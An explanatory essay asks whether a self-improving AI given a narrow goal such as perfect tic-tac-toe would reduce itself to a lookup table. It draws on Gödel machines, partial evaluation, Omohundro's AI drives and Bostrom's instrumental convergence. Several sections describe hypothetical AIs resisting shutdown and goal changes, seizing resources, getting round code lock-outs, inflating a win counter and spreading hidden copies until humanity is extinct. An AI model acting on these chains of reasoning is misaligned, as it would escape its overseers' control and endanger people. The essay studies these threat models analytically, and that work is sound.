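# Would a self-improving AI with a narrow goal reduce itself to a specialised program?

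## Seed AI and the question of the narrow goal

A seed AI is a program designed to become far more capable by repeatedly rewriting its own code. According to the LessWrong wiki, the term was coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

Suppose someone builds a seed AI and gives it one narrow goal, to play perfect tic-tac-toe. The best rewrite it can find may be a small program that only plays tic-tac-toe, and it would then stop improving. Or it may keep and extend its general abilities, because they help with almost any goal, including this one. Writers on self-improving AI have defended both outcomes, while others reject both, arguing that neither happens unless the designers build it in. The dispute also matters for broader goals, because Yudkowsky hoped to give a seed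 AI benevolent goals and needed them to survive every rewrite.

### What a seed AI was meant to be

In a mailing-list message of late 1999, Yudkowsky described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to invent nanotechnology. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, June 2001) treated it as the default course of events that a single seed AI would improve itself until it far surpassed human beings.

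Many programs improve with practice without being seed AIs. A spam filter updates its model of spam as users mark more messages, but its learning procedure stays as the programmers wrote it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides any self-improving process into an improver and a store of content that it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays the same. Yudkowsky's example is human culture, in which knowledge accumulates and each piece makes the next easier to acquire, but human brains have hardly changed in that time. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in content also improve the improver, and Yudkowsky puts seed AI in this class.

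The same distinction came up on SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed such designs. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had roughly divided self-modification into three kinds. The first was that of the human brain, which keeps its low-level learning mechanisms fixed while it picks up better learning techniques on top of them. In his reply, *Re: Seed AI milestones* (2002), Yudkowsky counted this as learning, and so as weak self-improvement. A mind that could alter its own neurons, or replace them with something else, would be capable of strong self-improvement.

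Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would need a fair amount of general intelligence before its rewrites were worth anything, and that human programmers would do nearly all the improving in the early stages. In another message of February 2002, *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, he guessed that 80 per cent of the effort would go into building general intelligence, 10 per cent into making it self-improving and 10 per cent into making it benevolent. So the AI in the tic-tac-toe case has wide abilities from the start, and the open question is whether it keeps them as it rewrites itself.

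It also needs them to rewrite itself. In July 1999 a correspondent worried that a program which practised only on itself would go round in a circle. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Seed AI* that self-optimisation breaks up into enough different subproblems to prevent this, and that the program would need no other kind of problem. If he was right, the tic-tac-toe AI needs many different skills to find a better version of itself, but almost none to play the game.

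### Goals, generality and Friendliness

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and the system judges a rewrite by that goal. An instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. Yudkowsky called them "supergoals" and "subgoals", and one of his examples was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue counted pieces when it evaluated a position, but the final goal in chess is to win, and pieces matter only as a means to that. A player who can win by giving up the queen should do so.

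An instrumental goal therefore gets its value from the goal it serves. In Yudkowsky's example, an action is worth 14.81 units to a system and an event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to that action, so the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the action loses value, so does the event. Likewise, if a system values intelligence only as a means, intelligence is worth keeping for as long as it helps.

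A narrow goal is a final goal that concerns one small, well-defined task, such as playing perfect tic-tac-toe, rather than a broad aim such as relieving poverty. A narrow goal can still be very hard to achieve, as with solving the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved statement about a mathematical function that is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions a sceptic's scenario in which an AI given this task turns the solar system into computing machinery and exterminates humanity in the process. Nobody would expect that AI to reduce itself to a specialised program before it found a proof. Tic-tac-toe is a clearer test because the goal is both narrow and trivial.

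Generality is the ability to do well on many different tasks, including new ones. A person who has learned chess can go on to learn cookery. A specialised program, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, does one task and has no means of learning another. Yudkowsky pictured a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, where a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to lift the rest of the surface.

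Yudkowsky uses "Friendliness" to mean goals that make an AI benefit people and keep doing so as it changes itself. He said it did not mean copying the human instinct for friendship. A Friendly AI in charge of a city's traffic would send cars down whichever side of the road led to fewer accidents, regardless of which side its programmers believed was safer.

### What counts as an improvement

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to list completely. In *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, Lomont (2024) counts 255,168 possible complete games. Many of them pass through the same positions, and only 5,478 different positions can arise in legal play, or 765 if rotations and mirror images count as the same. In *Number of legal tic-tac-toe (or noughts and crosses) positions after n plays*, an entry in an online catalogue of number sequences, Cox breaks the 765 down by the number of marks on the board. There is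 one position with no marks and there are three with one (corner, edge or centre). The count peaks at 204 with six marks, and there are 15 full boards.

A perfect player can get by with far fewer entries, since it needs an answer only for positions that its own earlier moves allow and where it is its turn. Lomont wrote these requirements as logical conditions and used a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, to search for the smallest table that met them. If the program goes first and takes the centre, 22 entries are enough, and if the opponent goes first, 74 are enough, which makes a table of 96 entries in total. Using this table, the program never lost in 100,000 games as first player and 100,000 as second against an opponent who moved at random.

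The table takes up 228 bytes. Lomont encodes a position as a nine-digit base-3 number, which fits into 15 bits, and a move is one of nine squares, which fits into four, so each of the 96 entries needs 19 bits. The table and the short piece of code that looks up its entries give a fair idea of a minimal program for the game, meaning the specialised program that fully achieves the goal with the least code and running time.

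Whether replacing a general AI with such a table is an improvement depends on the measure, since "improvement" here means only a higher score on a given measure. Suppose an AI plays tic-tac-toe and holds conversations, and a rewrite halves its time per move but deletes its language ability. Its score doubles if the measure is correct moves per second, and falls if the measure is the number of different tasks it can do. Nothing in the code determines which measure is right, but if the AI has a final goal, that goal supplies the measure.

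Even within the game, "perfect tic-tac-toe" covers at least two goals, which can favour different programs. Lomont also tested a player that uses the full set of positions. Against the random opponent, it won 96.84 per cent of its games when it moved first, and the small table won 95.78 per cent. When they moved second, the full player won 77.58 per cent and the small table 85.07. Neither lost a game. An AI whose goal is never to lose has no reason to prefer one to the other, unless it also counts the storage they use. An AI that always moves first and wants as many wins as possible against such an opponent should use the bigger table.

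Definitions of seed AI have tended to pass over the question of a narrow goal. According to LessWrong's entry, a seed AI improves itself "by becoming smarter within its original purpose". That phrase works when the purpose is large, but an AI whose purpose is tic-tac-toe can become smarter in ways that do nothing for its purpose, or serve its purpose better by becoming less smart. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, a later survey of how an AI might improve itself, says that an AI will optimise its ability to reach its goals, not pure general intelligence. Yudkowsky's account of the early stages also relies on an outside standard, because he expected a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself using simple performance metrics that the programmers would supply.

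### The argument for shrinking

With the measure fixed by the goal, the case for the small program runs as follows.

1. The AI accepts the rewrites that best serve its final goal.
2. That goal is trivial, for example to play perfect tic-tac-toe.
3. A small fixed program achieves the goal fully.
4. Every other part of the AI costs time or memory.
5. So the AI removes its own generality and ends as the small fixed program.

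Under premise 4, recursive self-improvement would end with the AI deleting the machinery that found the rewrite. Once the lookup table is in place, the ability to search for better versions of itself is as useless for tic-tac-toe as the ability to speak, and it probably takes up more space. The AI could not reverse the change afterwards, because a lookup table has no way to detect that the rewrite was a mistake.

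The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is weak. If the goal is only never to lose, a general AI that already plays without error achieves it as fully as the table does. Its spare abilities are useless but harmless, so it has no reason to keep or delete them. It would have a reason to remove them only if its measure of success penalised the use of time and memory, either because the designers wrote this into the goal or because a slow program will eventually miss a move. Many versions of the argument omit this condition, although it determines whether the AI shrinks or just stops changing itself.

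For some years the question was hard to see, because the people planning seed AI had large purposes in mind and nothing yet to experiment on. In August 2001, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001) set the first two milestones as getting the parts to work in isolation, then getting them all to work together to produce a single thought that the programmers had choreographed in advance. Self-rewriting was to come much later. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design of the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. It satisfies premise 1 by construction, whatever its goal.

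Between about 2010 and 2013, users of the LessWrong forum argued at length over which goals would lead an AI to improve itself, as part of a dispute over whether advanced AI was dangerous. Some held that self-improvement helps with nearly every final goal, so almost any task would lead an AI to improve itself. Their critics thought it was very hard to make a program improve itself but fairly easy to tell it when to stop, and they asked why an AI whose only goal was its task would do more than the task required.

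The rival positions reject different premises of the argument. Those who think that almost any goal calls for general ability deny premise 4. They grant that general intelligence uses memory, but think it is worth having because a program that understands its surroundings, unlike a table, can protect the computer it runs on. Others deny premise 1 because they think that a program, whatever its goal, has no tendency to search its own code for savings unless someone gave it one. Those who doubt that a goal can ever be finished question premise 3. The table has an answer for every position, but an AI may never be certain that the table contains no error, or that the next game will follow the same rules.

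One can also accept all four premises and deny the conclusion, because an AI whose goal is for a small tic-tac-toe player to exist can write one as a separate program and leave itself unchanged.

The example stipulates that premise 2 is true, but it is the premise that fails for the systems Yudkowsky wanted to build. He remarked in 2001 that a perfect piece of software would take twenty lines of code, and that Friendly behaviour, which differs from one possible future to another, would certainly appear to take more. He also required a Friendly AI to act well in situations nobody had told it about, so it could not simply look up what to do in a table.

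## The view that a narrow goal ends in a minimal program

The best support for the view that the AI would shrink comes from the Gödel machine, whose inventor described a situation in which it would delete most of its own software. Compiler writers already have a technique for turning general programs into specialised ones. Economic reasoning about memory and running time also supports the view.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

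*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs in steps numbered 1 to T. At each step, its state s is a string of bits that includes its program p. The computer receives inputs from its environment and sends back outputs. If its task were tic-tac-toe, the inputs would be the opponent's moves and the outputs would be the computer's moves.

The initial program divides its running time in a fixed ratio between a solver and a proof searcher. The solver computes outputs from inputs, which in this case means playing the game. It can start with any known problem-solving method, even a poor one. The proof searcher systematically runs small programs that generate proofs, looking for a proof that a particular change to p is worth making.

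A proof has to start from axioms, which are statements the machine accepts without proof. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the resources each computing instruction uses and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also include the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability, and the utility function, which is the machine's final goal written as a formula. Because the initial program contains these axioms, it contains a description of itself. This is possible without circularity, since a program can be written to print its own code.

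Designers can use any utility function that they can formalise. This is the typical one, in the slightly simpler form given by Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here t is the current step, r(t) is the reward at that step, Env is the state of the environment, and E_μ is the expected value given a probability distribution μ over what the environment may do. Utility is thus the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Intelligence and the ability to make further rewrites do not appear in the formula, so they count only through the rewards they bring.

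A candidate rewrite is a piece of code, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, that can overwrite any part of the software, including the axioms and the proof searcher. The machine runs it only after proving a target theorem of this form:

u(run *switchprog* at t₁) > u(do not run it at t₁)

The moment t₁ lies slightly in the future, because it takes time to check the proof and make the switch.

If the machine does not run the rewrite, it keeps its present program, and the searcher may later find something better. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of everything the searcher could still find. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine never takes a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a larger one, and he calls this global optimality. The result is relative to the axioms and the initial searcher, and the machine will not run a useful rewrite if it cannot prove that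 the rewrite is useful.

The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, which can be easy and doesn't require calculating either one. Suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of some routine in the searcher and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to carry out. The machine can prove that the rewrite increases utility without calculating by how much.

### Reward "by becoming dumb"

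Section 3.1 of the 2003 paper describes kinds of rewrite that a Gödel machine might make, none of which removes the searcher. The machine could change the ratio of running time between the solver and the searcher, or change the solver so that it does experiments and learns more about its environment. Given a hard problem and a lifetime of 100 years, it might spend ten of those years building itself faster hardware.

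Schmidhuber then considers "uninteresting environments", in which a machine maximises its reward "by becoming dumb". His example is the task of repeating one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible. He writes that in such cases the machine may delete most of its more time-consuming initial software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber repeated the passage in 2009, and elsewhere in that paper he gave an example in which the machine abandons a very general solver designed by Marcus Hutter. The solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward, while the environment gives the highest reward for repeatedly pressing a lever. He argues that if the axioms are simple enough, there is a short proof that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

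Schmidhuber did not expect the searcher to disappear in most cases. In many cases, he wrote, the machine would only speed up some of the searcher's routines or try proofs in a different order. He also thought the value of a limited rewrite would often be easier to prove than that of a total one. In his example, it is eight in the evening, the fridge is empty and the shops close at half past eight. The machine can prove that it should set off now without first working out the details of the route. Deleting the searcher is a much bigger step because it rules out every later rewrite, so the proof has to cover the rest of the machine's run.

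These two expectations are consistent, because the searcher justifies its running time only while there are improvements left to find. Tic-tac-toe is more varied than pressing a lever, since the right reply depends on the position, but the list of replies is short. Once the machine has that list, further thought can't improve its moves. A Gödel machine with this goal would have good reason to replace its solver with a table like Lomont's. If running time affected its reward, it would then have reason to delete the searcher too.

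### The gain from deleting the searcher

The size of the gain is easy to work out in the simplest case. Suppose that the machine earns one unit of reward for each game it does not lose, that a new game starts as soon as the last one ends, and that the solver never loses. The reward then depends only on how much running time the solver gets. Suppose the solver could finish R games per second if it had the whole computer to itself. If the searcher takes a fraction f of the time, the machine finishes R(1 − f) games per second. Without the searcher it finishes R, so deletion multiplies the rate of reward by

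R / [R(1 − f)] = 1 / (1 − f)

The rate doubles if f is 0.5, rises tenfold if f is 0.9, and rises by about 1 per cent if f is 0.01.

The machine can also reduce the searcher's share without deleting it. Cutting the share from 50 per cent to 1 per cent multiplies the rate of reward by 1.98, so the machine gets nearly all the gain from deletion and can still rewrite itself. But a program that maximises expected reward will also remove the last 1 per cent if it can prove that the searcher will never find anything useful again.

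That condition is hard to meet for a machine with a long life ahead of it. Take f = 0.5 again, and suppose one more rewrite would make the solver 1 per cent faster. If the machine deletes its searcher now, it earns R for the rest of its life. If it waits, it earns half as much until it finds the rewrite, then deletes the searcher and earns 1.01R. Waiting is better if the search takes less than about 2 per cent of the remaining life. With a century left, a 1 per cent improvement would be worth almost two years of searching. In tic-tac-toe, however, a reply takes a single look-up in a small table, and the ways of speeding that up should soon run out.

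The calculation also assumes that the solver can use the time that deletion frees. If the opponent takes a minute over each move, the machine can search for proofs while it waits, without taking time from the solver. The two sides of the target theorem are then equal. The original theorem requires a strict gain, so the machine does not change itself.

In 2009 Schmidhuber offered a relaxed version with "≥" in place of ">", under which the machine makes any change that it can prove will not make things worse. Against a slow opponent, such a machine might delete its searcher or make some other harmless change, depending on which proof it found first. Designers who want the small program can get it by including a penalty for every computing instruction in the axioms.

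### Partial evaluation

Deleting the searcher leaves the solver, which may itself be a general program. Compiler writers use a standard technique called partial evaluation to specialise such programs. It applies when a program takes several inputs and one of them will always be the same. The partial evaluator carries out in advance every step that depends only on the fixed input. The remaining steps form a new program that is usually faster.

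Take a function that raises a number x to the power n. It sets a result to 1 and a counter to n. As long as the counter is above zero, it multiplies the result by x and lowers the counter by one. Now fix n at 3. The partial evaluator does not know x, but it knows the value of the counter at every step, so it can go through the loop itself. It writes out a multiplication when the counter is at 3, another at 2 and another at 1. At zero the loop ends. The remaining program is 1 × x × x × x, which simplifies to

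x × x × x

The new program has no counter and no loop. It gives the same answer as the old one for every x, using two multiplications, but it can no longer compute a fourth power.

The same step works on a general game player, a program that takes a game's rules and current position and returns a move. Such a program needs code to read the rules, work out which moves they allow, and search ahead. If the rules are always those of tic-tac-toe, the rule-reading code can be removed. The check for legal moves becomes a check for empty squares, and the test for a win becomes a check of eight lines of three squares.

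The position still varies, but there are few enough positions that the partial evaluator can run the search on each one in advance, store the answers and drop the search code. If the general player had a component that learned from past games, the evaluator would drop that too, since learning could not improve answers that are already correct. Once the evaluator has also removed the positions that the program's own moves rule out, it has a table like the one Lomont built.

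No step in this process changes how well the program plays. The partial evaluator removes the general abilities because they handled inputs that no longer vary, so it needs no test of whether they were useful. This makes a small player easy to produce. But an ordinary partial evaluator leaves the original program in place, so the argument that the AI would shrink still needs a reason for the AI to overwrite itself.

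### Competition for memory and time

Scarce resources could be that reason. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro explained the economics in a lecture, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), beginning with the trade-off between a program's size and its speed. A programmer can often make a program faster by writing out its loops in full or by storing answers that it needs repeatedly. Doing this as far as possible turns the whole program into a look-up table, which is very fast but usually huge. A complete table for chess would not fit on any computer, but the table for tic-tac-toe is tiny, so the AI hardly has to choose between a small program and a fast one.

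Omohundro then considered two programs that share a fixed amount of memory, S. Each runs faster with more memory, but each extra kilobyte helps less than the one before. To make the total running time as short as possible, the next kilobyte should always go to the program that would gain more from it, until both would gain the same. If T₁ and T₂ are the running times and s₁ and s₂ the shares of memory, the best division satisfies

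dT₁/ds₁ = dT₂/ds₂, with s₁ + s₂ = S

He called the general rule the resource balance principle and applied it to any resource a system divides among its parts, including the time it spends on learning and the space it gives to each learned model. He thought the principle also applied to living things. For example, if an animal would gain more from slightly larger lungs than from a slightly larger heart, its lungs are too small.

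A made-up example shows how a part's share of space shrinks as the part matters less. Suppose that two programs share 100 kilobytes, that each takes 1/s seconds when it has s kilobytes, and that the first program's speed counts nine times as much towards the goal as the second's. The best division is then 75 kilobytes to the first and 25 to the second. If the first counts 900 times as much, the second gets only about 3 kilobytes. If the second does not matter at all, it should get nothing. Omohundro did not discuss a completely useless part, but this conclusion follows from his principle.

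A self-improving system has to divide its time between running its code and thinking about how to run it better. Omohundro treated this as one more economic decision. At some point acting is worth more than thinking further, so the system stops thinking and acts. In tic-tac-toe, it reaches that point more or less as soon as it has the table.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro listed efficiency among the tendencies he expected in systems with very different goals, unless something counteracted them. An improvement in efficiency uses resources once and helps for the rest of the system's life, so it should be made early. He expected such systems to make "every atom, every bit of storage" count towards their goals. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) applies the same drive to a system's choice of memories, theorems and language.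 By this reasoning, an AI whose only goal is to play tic-tac-toe well should not store English grammar if it could use the space for anything that helps it play.

As Omohundro remarked in the 2007 lecture, the principle does not apply if memory is plentiful, since extra size never slows a program down. He also did not think self-improving systems would end up small, because he expected them to have drives toward self-improvement and self-protection as well.

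### The best program for a given machine

In a set of slides, *Minds Making Minds* (2011), Omohundro proposed ranking tasks by the simplest agent that can do them optimally. He imagined a designer who chooses the best agent that fits within set limits on time and memory. For an agent on a line with food at one end and electric shocks at the other, the best strategy is always to move towards the food, which requires no senses. On a two-dimensional grid with food in the middle, the agent needs only a few fixed responses to what it senses.

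An agent needs to learn only if its designer is unsure about something. Omohundro's example was a choice between two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. The agent tries both for a while and then keeps pulling the one it believes is better. Harder tasks justify agents that reason about models of the world, and even harder tasks justify agents that improve themselves.

Tic-tac-toe is near the bottom of such a ranking. The board shows everything a player needs to know about the past, so a perfect player needs no memory, only a table with a fixed response to each position. A general method can take far more computation. Omohundro (2013) says in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* that the straightforward way to compute the ideal action takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps, where N is the number of turns, S the number of things the agent might sense on each turn,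 and A the number of actions open to it. With five turns, nine possible replies from the opponent and nine possible moves, this comes to about 17 billion steps. A search restricted to legal games would need far fewer, but still more than the single look-up needed with the table.

Omohundro also remarks in the slides that fully rational systems do not need to improve themselves. He meant systems with enough computing power to always work out the ideal action, whatever the task. For the goal of never losing at tic-tac-toe, a correct table already acts as such a system would, so it does not need to improve itself either, although it does not reason.

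Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had given this kind of standard a general name, bounded optimality, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program meets it if no other program running on the same machine would do better at the given task. Unlike a standard based only on whether an agent picks the best action, bounded optimality accounts for the time spent choosing, because a program that thinks for too long will do badly on a real machine. Russell and Subramanian claimed that it was possible to construct such programs and prove that they met the standard. They also suggested that AI could be usefully characterised as the study of bounded optimality, particularly for complex tasks and reasonably powerful computers.

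For a simple task, the best program may be very simple, regardless of how it was produced. Suppose a seed AI and a small table are alternatives for the same slow computer, and only the number of games counts. The table is the better program, even if the seed AI wrote it. On a fast computer that spends most of its time waiting for the opponent, the two may do equally well, in which case both are optimal. Bounded optimality doesn't specify how an AI would arrive at the best program. A Gödel machine could reach it by proof if its axioms were strong enough.

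### A small goal and a fixed world

The argument that the AI would shrink holds only if a small program can fully achieve the AI's goal. Nobody knows of a small program that plays chess perfectly, so a proof searcher with the narrow goal of winning at chess could keep finding better chess programs for a very long time.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine that has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify a proof. Like an AI set to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, this machine has to stay capable until it has the proof. After that it can earn no more reward, so a large program and a small one have the same utility, and the machine still has no reason to shrink.

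The case also assumes that the AI knows its environment and that it will not change. Partial evaluation is safe only if the fixed input stays fixed. If the opponent proposes a game on a four-by-four board, the table has no entry for it, whereas a general game player could read the new rules and keep playing. Whether a Gödel machine can rule out such a change depends largely on its axioms. If they guarantee that every future game will be ordinary tic-tac-toe, the machine may be able to prove that its searcher is useless. If they allow the rules to change, the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the reward the machine could earn under the new rules with the searcher's help, and the proof may fail.

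The environment also includes the computer that the program runs on, which a table cannot protect. Schmidhuber's utility function accounts for this, because a machine that runs longer has more steps in which to collect rewards. Deleting the machine's general abilities multiplies its reward per step by 1/(1 − f), but its total reward rises by the same factor only if it runs just as long without them. If f is 0.5, the deletion doubles the reward per step, but it lowers the total if it cuts the machine's remaining running time by more than half.

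## The view that almost any goal calls for general ability

Whether general abilities pay for themselves by keeping the machine running depends on how much risk they remove. Suppose that each year there is a chance p that something ends the run, perhaps because a disk fails or the owner needs the computer. A machine that holds only the table can then expect to run for 1/p years. A general AI might foresee some of these events and prevent them, which lowers its yearly risk to q and lets it expect 1/q years, although it spends a fraction f of its time on things other than play. Over its whole life, the general AI finishes more games if

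(1 − f) / q > 1 / p, which is the same as q < p(1 − f)

If f is 0.01, it only has to cut the yearly risk by a little over 1 per cent.

Omohundro's resource balance principle supports the case for shrinking, but he also gave the best-known argument against it. He thought that several instrumental goals, including staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. Pursuing them in a world full of people and other machines takes far more ability than playing tic-tac-toe.

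### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot built to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. He explained the argument step by step in a talk that year, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. This definition applied whatever the goal was, and whether the system used neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

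Such a system can change its own software and hardware. A chess robot that finds a faster algorithm, or a way to learn faster, plays better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to look for such changes. Mistakes also last, and the worst would be to change its goal by accident. Omohundro therefore expected the robot to study its own design in detail before changing anything, and to write its goal down explicitly so that later versions would keep it. He thought designers could not prevent self-modification by locking the robot out of its own code, because it could build a second agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software and modify that instead.

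The robot would also remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle, spending time and energy without ending up better off. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a system that can inspect its own structure can look for all of them. Omohundro expected such a system to end up close to an ideal agent that always maximises expected utility.

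Self-protection follows from the goal in the same way. If someone unplugs the robot, it can't play chess, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to prevent people from adding draughts to its goal, because it would then play less chess. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. If the quickest way to get them is to break into computers or rob banks, a goal concerned only with chess gives the robot no reason not to.

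In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), each drive takes the form of a conditional. If the goal is to play good chess, and better algorithms would mean better play, the robot should try to improve its algorithms. This makes it easy to test the drives on a different game. Two versions of the tic-tac-toe goal give very different results:

| Drive | Goal: never to lose | Goal: to play as many games as possible without losing |
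|---|---|---|
| Improve its algorithms | No, since it already never loses | Yes, while it can still play faster |
| Acquire resources | No | Yes, since more computers can play more games |
| Protect itself | No, since a machine that is off loses no games | Yes |
| Protect its goal | Yes, since with another goal it might start to lose | Yes |
| Copy itself | No | Yes |

An AI whose only goal is never to lose could even achieve it by refusing to play. Omohundro avoided this in a later version of the example by rewarding the robot for winning as many games as possible against good players. He admitted that the drives fail for some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thought such goals did not matter for most real systems. However, four of the five drives also fail for the goal of never losing at tic-tac-toe, which is hardly perverse.

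### Bostrom's exceptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis, as stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent AI could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and still have reasons to acquire resources.

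Of the goals on Bostrom's list, cognitive enhancement matters most for an AI deciding whether to keep its generality. Bostrom included it mainly because an agent that reasons better makes better decisions, and so is more likely to achieve its goals. But he allowed more exceptions here than Omohundro had. Some kinds of intelligence may be useless for a given goal, and an agent has no general reason to seek those. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. If intelligence takes time, effort, storage or processing, an agent may prefer to have less of it. An agent may also have a final goal that involves not knowing certain facts, or do better in dealings with others if they can see that it is ignorant.

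Bostrom also doubted that an agent would try to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. A bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are and saves the effort of correcting them.

Standard models of decision-making give the same result for knowledge. In these models, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision with it minus the expected value of the best decision without it. This value is never negative, but it is zero for information that will never change a decision. Nearly everything a general intelligence knows would therefore have no value to an AI whose only decisions are moves in tic-tac-toe.

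Bostrom mentions the sea squirt as an animal that gives up abilities it no longer needs. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom was sure that an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly in only one case, when its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it prefers. An AI that wants to play as many games as possible has an unbounded goal and might also be in that position. An AI that wants to avoid losing the next game has a bounded goal, and Bostrom's exception for enhancement whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits applies to it directly, unless something outside the game makes intelligence useful to it.

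### Threats from outside the game

Defenders of this view can accept that a small lookup table is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. But they argue that an AI with this goal must do more than choose moves, because the games take place in a world where things can go wrong.

Someone may switch the machine off. Omohundro expected a system facing this risk to strengthen its hardware, store its data redundantly with error detection, spread its copies across different places and defend itself against intruders and deception. A fixed program can do some of this. An ordinary error-correcting code protects stored data from random damage, and a second computer can take over if the first fails. But no fixed list of defences covers everything a determined person might try, so a general AI has an advantage against people who adapt.

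If someone moves a mark on the board while Lomont's program waits, or a faulty camera reports a nought as a cross, the program looks up the wrong entry or finds none. It has no model of the physical board, so it can't detect the error. An AI that understood cameras and people could check the report against what it expected to see.

The AI may also be wrong about having succeeded. Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot will contain a counter of the games it has won. If its goal is to make the counter as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. If its goal is to win actual games, the counter is only evidence of wins and may be inaccurate. The table can also become corrupted, since one flipped bit can turn a correct reply into a losing one.

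Bostrom argued that an AI that cares only about what happens in a small region of space, such as its home planet, would still have reason to gather resources from outside it. The AI could use them to compute better ways of using the region and to build stronger defences around it. With self-replicating spacecraft, gathering more would keep getting easier, so the AI might continue indefinitely even if each further defence added very little. The same argument would apply if the region were only a table with a tic-tac-toe board on it.

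How far this supports keeping generality depends on the value of q. Programs on ordinary computers mostly stop running for mundane reasons, many of which can be prevented by simple measures that need no intelligence. General ability helps only with the risk that remains. It also adds a risk, because people who discover that their tic-tac-toe program is copying itself to other machines will try to shut it down, while they would have no reason to fear a small table. Unless the AI is powerful enough to prevent this, or careful enough to stay within what its owners accept, q could be higher than p.

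### An AI asked to add one and one

Participants in debates on the LessWrong forum made a version of the argument with an even simpler task. In their version, an AI has the goal of computing 1 + 1, and the shortest program that does this is about one instruction long.

1. The AI computes the answer, 2.
2. A rational AI is never completely certain of anything. It puts the probability that it has achieved its goal at 0.99999999999999983.
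3. If it has already succeeded, nothing it does from now on makes any difference to its utility. Its choices matter only in the remaining 0.00000000000000017, so it acts entirely for the sake of that possibility.
4. More time and more computers would let it check the answer more thoroughly.
5. Its owners surely did not build it just to compute 1 + 1, so they will probably give it a new goal soon, which would end the checking.
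6. It could hide copies of itself around the world to continue the work. But people might find the copies, and so might later versions of the AI with other goals.
7. The copies can expect more checking time if they remove these threats first, so they do. Humanity is extinct within a few months.

The second premise is less secure than it looks, because a program may round a small doubt to zero. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic would round a doubt a quarter as large to exactly zero. The fifth and seventh premises also assume a great deal about the AI's position, including that no rival is nearly as capable.

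But the third premise carries the weight, because it removes every reason not to act. Say that a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, that the AI's doubt is ε, and that a further check would find and correct an error with probability d. The check is worth ε × d. If it costs c, the AI should run it only if

ε × d > c

When c is zero, any doubt is enough to keep the AI checking. When c is a trillionth of the value of a correct answer, it is nearly 6,000 times the most that any check could be worth, so the AI stops. The person who made the argument accepted that a simple change, such as counting the goal as complete above a certain probability, would prevent the endless checking. Bostrom attached the same condition to his example of an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could go on testing the paperclips forever, and acquire more resources for the tests, provided that this had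 no relevant disadvantage for it and no other action had a higher expected utility.

The argument for shrinking depends on the opposite assumption, that the AI is penalised for the time and memory it uses, including for every check. The AI may go on checking forever if there is no penalty, but it stops checking and shrinks if the penalty is heavy enough. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether the penalty for keeping a general mind is greater than the expected loss from the errors and threats that only a general mind would catch.

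### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky described how an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis might convert the solar system into computing machinery, if the proof were only an instrumental goal of a Friendly AI that did not think far enough ahead. He thought this unlikely, because a simple check on how many grams of matter a plan affects would prompt the AI to examine the consequences, and an AI able to convert the solar system would be clever enough to see that doing so was unfriendly.

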